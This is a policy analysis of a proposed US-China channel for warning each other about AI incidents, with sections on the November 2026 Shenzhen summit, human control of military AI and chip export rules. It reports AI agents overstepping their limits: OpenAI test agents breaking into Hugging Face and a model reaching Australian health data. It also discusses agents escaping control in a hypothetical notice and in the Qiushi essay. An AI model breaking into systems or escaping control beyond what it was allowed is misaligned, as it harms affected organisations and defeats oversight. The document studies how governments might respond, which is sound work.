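The link was most useful in the fall of 2020, when General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that Trump was not about to manufacture a crisis with China before the election. Its worst failure came in February 2023, when China's defense minister refused a call after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) lists further failures on other lines. After American aircraft bombed the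 Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's call for several days. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in 2001, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador. Elmgren and Koh say that calls on the leaders' hotline also went unanswered that year. In 2022, neither Milley nor the defense secretary could reach his counterpart during Pelosi's visit.

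### What counts as an incident

The only official threshold comes from Bessent's remarks in Manhattan. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) summarizes it as incidents that "could threaten national security", which could cover almost any incident or almost none, depending on who decides.

Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), offer a more usable definition of an incident: a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, and which endangers life or property enough to require "an urgent large-scale response". A model that slowly gets worse would not count. Their examples include a malfunctioning autonomous system and the theft of a frontier model's weights by a non-state group. They would send attacks that are clearly the work of a government to other channels, since the two sides would only argue about them.

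Xiao, the Tsinghua specialist, has a longer list that includes unexpected behavior by a frontier model, large AI failures in critical infrastructure and newly found weaknesses in AI systems. Under it, Washington might send a warning before anything had gone wrong.

It is harder to decide which channel should handle military incidents. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wants a dedicated military hotline, because one country's automated cyber defenses might react to suspicious activity and the other might mistake the reaction for an attack. Baptista and Chen (2026) describe this and other ideas from a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. IAPS would prefer civilian agencies, which it expects to be less affected when relations worsen. Godek and Elmgren would leave military AI in the physical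 world to existing defense channels.

A civilian channel could miss incidents like one from spring 2026. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The US military hurriedly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to a CNN report that *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts. The model had made a mistake that people believed, but no AI system had escaped or broken into anything. The danger of war was more direct than in most hacking accidents, yet the Pentagon would have been very unlikely to tell Beijing that it had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a faulty report.

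The 1986 convention suggests a simpler threshold than national security, namely whether an accident's effects have crossed a border or may do so. An AI version would cover any system that has reached networks in the other country, or could reach them before its developer regains control. Officials could judge this faster than a threat to national security, and companies would not have to report accidents that stay inside their own test environments. But the threshold would also leave out near misses, which are often the most instructive kind of accident.

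### From the company to the government

Washington and Moscow set up the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987 to exchange arms control messages around the clock. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) points out that governments owned the missiles covered by Cold War agreements, so they knew when something had gone wrong with one, whereas companies build and run frontier models. Some of the summer's break-ins became known only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, sees some value in copying the centers but thinks it pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies.

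Congress has passed no general law requiring AI developers to tell the federal government about such accidents. California's law gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but that office has no part in talks with China. The European Union requires makers of the largest models to report serious incidents to its AI Office "without undue delay", according to the law firm act legal's page *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. An American company might therefore have to report an accident to the EU but not to the US federal government.

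China's rules look stricter, at least for cybersecurity. Since November 2025, network operators have had four hours to report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident. China's national emergency plan also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Elmgren and Koh still consider incident reporting underdeveloped in both countries. They would start the channel anyway, because building it will take time and AI is advancing quickly.

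Under the proposal, American companies would report incidents through CAISI, which already has testing agreements with the leading developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of those developers, runs channels for members to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, but it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. It could help companies recognize a common problem, but it can't replace a report to the government.

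Lawyers may delay the first report even when engineers want to send it, because an admission could be used in a lawsuit. The European Commission has tried to ease this worry by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Congress could go further and bar courts from using a prompt report as evidence against the company that sent it. Companies would then have less to lose by reporting early, though victims would understandably object if the protection also covered the accident itself.

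### Who decides, and what the notice says

Baptista and Chen note that American responsibility for AI is spread across the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. Bessent's Treasury negotiated the channel but has no obvious reason to run it around the clock. Elmgren and Koh would give the lead to the State Department, which already hosts the American end of the nuclear risk center, with CAISI supplying the technical knowledge.

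For China, they suggest pairing the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. The foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, which is used to formal notifications but would need help understanding a technical one. They also consider letting the regulator lead, so that a warning reaches specialists without first going up through the political hierarchy.

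Once each government has named an agency to run the channel, it must still decide who can approve a notice. At the nuclear risk centers, a duty officer can send most messages because a treaty already specifies what to report. Without agreed criteria, each AI notice would be a political decision, and the request might go up to a president who has said he does not want to "open it up" to China. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing on a short list of events that officials must report without seeking approval. But IAPS wants the channel to be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments, which makes it easier to accept but also easier to ignore. As a compromise, each government could publish its own list and instruct its officials to follow it, without any treaty obligation to the other.

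The notice can be short. Elmgren and Koh would limit it to technical facts and leave out accusations, intelligence and arguments about AI governance. They suggest that the two sides base a standard form on existing ones, such as the OECD's framework for reporting AI incidents. A status line, drawn from Jiang's hotline idea, would be a useful addition. One government could use it to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

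A first notice might state that an American company lost control of an AI agent at a certain hour, that the agent has entered servers at certain addresses in China, that the company has cut off the agent's access to computing power, and that officials do not yet know whether copies are still running. It would end with the name of someone to contact. The sender would not have to explain how the agent works or why it escaped.

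### How fast, and who answers

A quick notice may be incomplete, because on the first day the developer may not know how many systems its agents reached or whether they left anything behind. The 1986 convention has countries report the basic facts at once and the rest later. An AI agreement could set a deadline of a few hours for the first notice and a day for the next one, counting from when the government learns of the incident. Counting from the incident itself would be fairer to the country affected, but the deadline could pass before the company tells its government.

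Each side also needs someone to read the notice. Xiao would start with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and build a fuller mechanism later. Her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao would add agreed incident classes and emergency procedures, which he thinks would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

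Text suits this purpose better than a phone call. Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's proposal for a text line on which the receiver can confirm that a message has arrived without formally replying. A junior Chinese officer who could not discuss an incident with an American might still be able to confirm receipt. *Avoiding the Abyss* (Swaine, 2024) counts nine major crises between the two countries since 1949 and likewise proposes a "non-conversation channel", along with designated crisis managers.

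Elmgren and Koh want staff on both sides to use the line regularly when nothing is wrong. These exchanges would show whether the contacts are still in their jobs and whether the translations make sense. Officials would also get used to receiving routine messages, so an alarming one would not be their first.

### What the receiver may do with a notice

Suppose Washington notifies Beijing that an American AI agent is operating out of control in Chinese hospital networks. The Chinese regulator would want to warn the hospitals, but it couldn't if it had to keep the notice entirely secret. Beijing might also want to publish the notice to embarrass Washington, or pass the technical details to its own hackers. The September texts neither permit nor forbid any of these uses.

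Under the 1986 convention, a country may use the information it receives without restriction, unless the sender provided it in confidence. The same rule would be a reasonable starting point for an AI channel, with two levels of secrecy. Warning signs, such as the addresses an agent uses, could go to anyone who needs to defend a network, while details of an unrepaired flaw would stay with a few named officials.

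Nobody could check whether those officials kept their word. A 2021 Chinese rule requires companies to report newly found software flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and Microsoft has suggested that state hackers benefit from it. The US government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to keep secret for its spies to use. Each side would therefore assume that anything it sent might be used against it, and would write its notices with that in mind.

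Godek and Elmgren also propose that the two sides review incidents together afterward. These reviews could be more useful than the warnings themselves, judging by the 1972 agreement, under which officers could sort out repeated problems at yearly meetings while nobody was in danger. An AI review might find, for example, that both countries' developers let test agents reach the internet too easily.

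### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents is a good test of these choices. About 700 agents took part, according to Lim and Kok. The agents, their developer and the victim were all American.

Whether the intrusion would have met the threshold depends on the definition. It fits Xiao's category of unexpected behavior by a frontier model. It also fits most of the IAPS definition, because the agents behaved unexpectedly and put a company's property at risk, but it probably did not require a large-scale response. Bessent's threshold is the hardest to apply. An official could easily have decided that one American company's break-in at another did not threaten any country's national security, especially China's.

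Under the cross-border test, however, there was a case for a notice. Chinese developers publish many of their models on Hugging Face, and organizations everywhere download them. An intruder who altered a popular file could have planted malicious software in thousands of other networks, some of them Chinese. Even if the agents never touched such a file, nobody could have been sure of that in the first hours, so the case for a notice was strongest then.

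Neither company could have written a good notice alone. Hugging Face could see that something had broken in, but a victim cannot tell an accident from an attack from its own servers alone. Once OpenAI knew what the agents were doing, it could have explained that they came from a test. CAISI would have needed to hear from both companies and combine their accounts. No federal AI law required either company to contact CAISI.

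With a prompt notice, China's regulator could have told Chinese developers to check their files on the platform and replace the passwords and keys they used there. It could also have asked Chinese network operators to look for the same pattern of activity. The notice would have revealed that an American company had agents capable of breaking into a real business, which would have interested Beijing for reasons beyond the incident itself. But Beijing learned this anyway when the companies' accounts became public, so the notice would have revealed it only slightly earlier.

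Xiao also cites Hugging Face's use of an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai as evidence that countries need to cooperate when AI fails unexpectedly. But Hugging Face could download the model without asking anyone in Beijing, so a government channel would not have helped it get the model.

Suppose the same agents had broken into ModelScope, a similar platform run by the Chinese company Alibaba. Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders working for days from American servers. Without a warning, they would have had little reason to doubt that it was a state operation. This scenario would meet all the proposed thresholds, including Bessent's if Beijing treated the break-in as an attack. It is also the scenario in which OpenAI's lawyers and American officials would have had the most to lose by admitting what had happened.

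A similar incident occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI model got into Australia's health statistics, EconoTimes reports. The Australian public heard about it only in late September. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. As a friendly country, Australia had little reason to suspect an American attack, but a Chinese ministry that found the same model on its servers would have been more suspicious.

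### Would the warnings help?

**A notice can reveal weaknesses.** If Washington explained which flaw an AI agent had used, Chinese hackers could try the same flaw on every American system that still had it. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. A first notice can usually leave out the flaw, since defenders can often block an intruder once they know which addresses it uses and how it behaves.

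The worry is also weaker once the agent is inside a Chinese network, because Chinese investigators then have their own records and can probably identify the flaw themselves. Withholding details of the flaw would mainly delay the repair. The decision is harder when the agent has not yet reached China but might. An official then has to choose between protecting American systems and protecting Chinese ones, and would almost certainly choose the American ones.

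**A false or late notice can mislead the receiver.** A government could attack its rival and then send a notice blaming a runaway AI agent. It could tell the same lie without a channel, but a standard form might make the lie more convincing. The receiver's best protection is to compare the notice with its own records and ask for updates, since the sender would have to keep a false story consistent with new evidence. Lying would also make the government's later notices less credible, even when they were true.

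Honest mistakes are probably the more common danger. An early notice may understate how far an AI agent has spread, so the receiver may relax too soon. Marking each statement as confirmed or suspected would help.

A channel also makes silence more alarming. If Beijing found an American AI agent in its power grid and had received no warning, it might conclude that the intrusion was deliberate. But Washington might not know about it, because the company had told nobody. This is the best argument for Al-Sayed's view that the channel needs to be backed by regulation of companies. Until American developers must report such accidents, US officials should tell Beijing that the lack of a warning does not mean an intrusion was deliberate.

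**An accident is hard to prove.** In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that EconoTimes describes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria for warnings and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Al-Sayed points out that the 2022 US nuclear policy seemed to leave room for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, possibly including cyberattacks, and an AI agent that strayed into military command networks might look like such an attack.

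Washington could not prove that it had not directed the agents, but it could warn Beijing before China noticed anything, shut the agents down, and help Chinese engineers find any that remained. These steps would work against an attacker's interests, so they would provide evidence that a denial alone would not. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes a rule, agreed in advance, that only humans may start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. If both governments adopted it, a claim that an agent had acted alone would be somewhat easier to believe, though neither could verify that the other obeyed.

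**China may not answer.** The existing hotlines have a poor enough record that Americans should plan for this. Freeman and McFarland attribute it partly to the Chinese system, in which lower officials cannot speak to a foreign government until the leaders have agreed on a position, which may take days. Chinese leaders also see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders" that encourage American forces to take risks near China. They might likewise see an AI channel that makes accidents less dangerous as permission for American companies to keep testing carelessly.

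There are reasons to expect a better record with AI. In an interview published by the Institute for Security and Technology (2024), an expert on China said that Beijing tends to favor private, direct contact with the other government when it really fears escalation. Freeman and McFarland make a similar distinction. Beijing welcomed Milley's reassurance in 2020, when it thought an American attack might be coming, but refused to talk in 2023, when Washington wanted to discuss China's own balloon. A warning about an American AI agent would resemble the 2020 call, because it would give Beijing information it wanted about a danger from outside. Such a warning can also work without a reply, as long as someone reads it and checks the networks.

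Warnings from China are the weaker part of the arrangement. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American bank, a Chinese official would have to report the embarrassment to superiors, wait for the leadership to agree on a position, and then admit the break-in to a rival. The Chinese regulator might know about the incident within four hours and still be unable to tell Washington for days. A text line with a receipt button would not shorten that delay. Beijing would have to authorize an official in advance to warn Washington about such incidents.

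## The Shenzhen summit of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting the APEC leaders. In September, their governments had promised another round of AI talks by the end of November, and they still had to work out almost everything about the incident channel. After the summit, Trump and Bessent described two new understandings on AI, one about guardrails and one about military decisions. Neither government has published a text of either understanding.

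### The run-up

Trump sounded less hostile to safeguards as the summit approached. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. A guardrail that applied to both countries would meet this condition more easily than a purely American one, so the remark could be used to argue for a deal with Beijing, though Trump does not seem to have done so.

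Bessent remained in charge of the China talks. On 21 September, the day after the Manhattan meeting, he told CNBC that senior officials from both countries would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and how to communicate during an incident. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that he hoped they would start on protocols covering non-state groups and AI agents that escape control. He also blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face break-in and said the labs could slow down whenever they wanted.

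Bessent set out a fuller agenda in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". He also mentioned the incident channel, which the September agreement already included.

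The testing exchange was the bigger step for Washington, because comparing tests shows a rival what American specialists look for and perhaps what they miss, while a warning about an accident reveals only what has already gone wrong. Less than two months earlier, Trump had said that a country in the lead does not "open it up". Bessent did not say how much the Americans would share. He warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries and said the American aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

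At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for cooperation in trade, science and culture and for careful handling of differences. In Phoenix TV's account, he did not take up the testing proposal. In an editorial on 12 November, the state newspaper China Daily supported talks to control AI risks but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China.

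### No record of the November talks

There is no public record that the promised round of talks took place. The White House had promised it in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), its fact sheet on Xi's September visit. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming. A week later, five days after the leaders met, an essay by Gilad Abiri on the Chinese news site Caixin also described the next dialogue as set for November. Neither government seems to have announced a date, a list of participants or a result.

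The White House issued fact sheets after the Beijing and Washington summits but does not seem to have issued one after Shenzhen. China published accounts of the leaders' meeting in Chinese and English. The longer one, Xinhua's Chinese readout, names four of the officials who sat with Xi: Cai Qi, Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Huang Kunming. Bessent had traveled with Trump, so both leaders of the Manhattan talks, Bessent and He Lifeng, were in Shenzhen. But the readout does not mention a separate meeting on AI, and none of the four officials it names runs a technical agency.

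The governments may have counted the summit itself as the November exchange. They had apparently counted the Manhattan trade talks as the first, and Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. In that case, the second round consisted of what the two presidents said about AI during a meeting that also covered Taiwan, trade and drugs. Officials may instead have met quietly, or the round may have been delayed. Bessent's first timetable, in May, slipped by more than two months.

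According to the Chinese readout, Xi told Trump that the key to keeping relations stable was to act on what the leaders had agreed, and that communication between their teams "must keep up". He may have had some delay in mind. He was talking about the whole relationship, but the remark also applies to the AI talks. Trump and Xi had by then agreed to them in May and again in September, and their officials had still not published an agenda.

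The incident channel is in a similar state. In an interview that the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV aired in early October, Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who now heads the Asia Society, said he understood that the channel was already operating. Rudd knows officials in both capitals, so his remark deserves some weight. But five weeks later Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, and neither government has named the office that would answer a warning. Rudd may have been referring to a temporary arrangement between officials.

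### What the leaders said they agreed

The claimed results look different once they are sorted by who made each claim and whether anyone wrote it down.

| Claimed result | American account | Chinese account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two countries need "joint guardrails" | Trump said so | Not mentioned | One side, spoken |
| AI should always stay under human control | Bessent had proposed similar language | Xi's view, in the readout | One side, written |
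| Humans must take part in military decisions made with AI | Bessent said so on television | Not mentioned | One side, spoken |
| The two countries should work together on AI | Trump said both leaders were very interested | Both leaders' view, in the readout | Both, in general terms |
| Officials will compare how they test models | Bessent expected it before the summit | Not mentioned | No reported result |

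**Joint guardrails.** Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) added that the leaders had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Its word "minimum" implies that there would be few guardrails, but not that both countries would adopt them, as "joint" does. On the flight home from Beijing in May, Trump had spoken more tentatively of "possibly working together for guardrails", also without making clear what they would be.

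Trump spoke differently in public that day, telling the APEC leaders that the United States opposed robust regulation. Euronews reported that he and Xi had set out contrasting approaches. Trump may see no contradiction, since he had already called a voluntary accord with American companies "morally binding" and could be thinking of something equally informal with Xi.

Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The only agreement Xinhua attributes to both sides is to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The readout does not list what the plan will cover, but it could include a section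 on AI.

In Shenzhen, Xi's one reported sentence on AI was entirely about safety. He had also asked for human control at the White House in September, but in Xinhua's account of those talks the request followed a passage about competition, cooperation and exchanging views on AI's benefits as well as its risks. The Shenzhen wording is closer to how Washington described the purpose of the talks in 2023, when Beijing preferred to discuss AI in general. However, one sentence is weak evidence of a change in policy, and a short readout has little room to mention benefits.

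The readouts also differ on what Trump said. In the longer Chinese text, he calls for more cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The shorter English version omits this remark. In September, Xinhua had attributed the term "artificial intelligence" to him. Chinese officials now seem willing to use "super intelligence" when they report what he says, while keeping their own term for everything else.

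### The claim about military decisions

On 20 November, after returning to Washington, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and to keep SI from acting autonomously in "major military actions". This was the most specific claim of the summit, and he listed it among the trip's major achievements. Later in the interview he said that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne.

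No written statement from either government mentions an agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI, as Voice of America pointed out that month. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted at the end of November that neither side had explained how it would work. Perhaps Xi stated his general principle about human control, Trump agreed with it, and Bessent then described the armed forces as the most important case. Alternatively, the leaders may have discussed military AI, and Beijing may have left it out of its account because the details were unsettled.

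CCTV's October program gives some reason to think China would accept a statement of this kind. The broadcaster said that the two leaders had affirmed in Lima in 2024 that they would develop military AI in a prudent and responsible way, a line that China's own readout from Lima had left out. State television does not speak for the foreign ministry, but it would be unlikely to credit Xi with a commitment that Beijing rejected.

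If the two governments put Bessent's version in writing, it would cover much more than the 2024 Lima statement, which applies only to the decision to use nuclear weapons and does not refer directly to AI. Bessent's version would name AI and extend to conventional forces, including drones, missiles and possibly cyberattacks. It would also bring back autonomous weapons, which were on the agenda leaked before the Beijing summit but were later left out of Bessent's own protocol.

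How much further it would go depends on which of Bessent's sentences the governments used. Many warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. A rule about "any" military decision would forbid that, and neither navy would accept it. A rule about launching "major" operations would allow such guns, but it would also allow an AI system to choose targets for weeks after a general approved the start of a campaign.

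The wording is also weaker than Lima's in one respect. In 2024, the governments agreed to maintain human *control* over a decision, whereas Bessent spoke of humans being *involved*. An officer who approves an AI system's recommendation after a glance is involved in the decision but arguably does not control the outcome.

The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo, which nearly led American forces to board the vessel in the spring, shows why the difference matters. People were involved throughout. According to a CNN correspondent quoted by CCTV, a further, last-minute review prevented a confrontation when an officer found that a chatbot had helped write the report and had misidentified the cargo. A useful rule would therefore require someone to check where the information came from and give that person enough time to do it, but Bessent's formula includes neither requirement.

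Bessent runs the Treasury, so a written rule would also need the defense department's agreement on what "major" and "involved" mean, and Chinese commanders would face the same questions. The American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy early in 2026 that calls for an "AI-first" fighting force, CCTV reported.

Neither country could easily check whether the other was following a written rule. Very few people can decide to use a nuclear weapon, but thousands of drones may carry software that an update could switch from remote control to full autonomy. Inspecting a drone one day would therefore reveal little about how it would operate the next. A written rule could still help, because each military would have to turn it into orders and training for its officers, and each government could ask the other about an apparent breach.

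A rule that a human must always be involved could also make the incident channel harder to use. Suppose an American drone sank a Chinese patrol boat because its software failed. Washington would normally have every reason to say quickly that nobody had ordered the attack, but under the rule it would be admitting a breach, and officials might hesitate. The governments could avoid this by stating that a prompt report of a malfunction does not count as a violation.

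Trump and Xi also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen that day. The three announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had proposed asking Russia to accept the Lima sentence. If the three countries keep working on nuclear risks together, the United States and China would have a natural place to do that.

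### The rule on remote access to chips

On the day Trump and Xi met, a new American rule on AI chips took effect. Earlier export controls mainly restricted where the chips could go. A Chinese company could avoid these controls by renting computing time in another country, such as Malaysia. It would upload its data and code to a data center there, train a model on Nvidia chips that never entered China, and download the result.

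The rule requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS is the Commerce Department's export control office. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has finished collecting comments, so the department can still revise it. Data center owners are now responsible for knowing who their customers really are, which may be difficult when a customer is a newly registered company in a third country.

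The rule could set Chinese developers back considerably. Unnamed sources cited by The Business Times said that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all remote access. The sources may have an interest in making the rule look either effective or harmful, but the estimate suggests that Chinese labs had come to rely heavily on rented chips.

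Bessent defended the restrictions in the interview where he announced the military understanding. He said that remote access "has been curtailed" and that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy under license. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them while China built up its own chip industry, which he believed was "probably many years behind".

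The department had announced the new steps on 16 November, three days before the summit. In September, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua had asked both governments not to impose new technology restrictions just before a meeting. Whether or not the White House chose the date deliberately, it evidently did not think the AI talks required it to wait.

Beijing did not cancel the summit over the dispute, and neither of Xinhua's readouts mentions chips. Xi asked the two sides to address each other's trade concerns, which presumably include the controls. China Daily had made the complaint more plainly a week earlier. Chinese leaders may have valued a calm summit more than a public protest.

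Analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that the new curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington would test the truce between the two countries. On 24 November, the United States put Megaspeed and several other Southeast Asian companies, one of them with links to Alibaba, on its export blacklist, according to Caixin. By 3 December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defense bill, The Washington Sun reported.

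### The warning in Qiushi

That month, the Chinese Communist Party's main journal of theory, *Qiushi*, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

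Party officials read *Qiushi* to learn which ideas the leadership approves, so an essay there carries more weight than one by a university professor. The essay does not commit the government to any policy, but it weakens the American suspicion that Beijing talks about AI safety only to get chips. If Beijing wanted safety talks only as a bargaining tool, it would have little need to tell its own officials, in Chinese, that AI might threaten human survival.

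The essay does not bring the two governments' positions closer, though. As its title indicates, it is about global governance. Beijing sees the danger as a reason for worldwide rules centered on the UN, which American officials have spent more than a year rejecting. If Chinese officials come to the dialogue more worried than before, they may ask for more than Washington wants to discuss.

In an essay in Caixin, Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because a notification system works only after something has gone wrong. Such talks would go further than an incident channel but not as far as worldwide rules. He sees an idea that has become official American policy as the obstacle. Bessent's proposal to compare pre-release tests would be a modest start, since each government could learn from the other's methods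 without requiring anything of its companies.

### Toward the Miami summit

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit that Trump will host in Miami. In September, they promised to support each other's summits. The unresolved issues that Reuters listed for Miami were economic, chiefly the tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the trade truce, which expires in January. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

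AI could easily be overlooked among these subjects, as it nearly was in the May fact sheets. But some of the unfinished work is small enough for a short meeting. The governments could announce a date for the missing round of talks and name the offices at each end of the incident channel. Agreeing on a sentence to publish about military decisions would probably take longer, because officials needed more than a year to settle a narrower one in the Lima negotiation.

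Britain, which wants a single set of global safety standards for AI, takes over the G20 chair from the United States in 2027. The Trump administration will then have to respond to that proposal in a forum that includes China.
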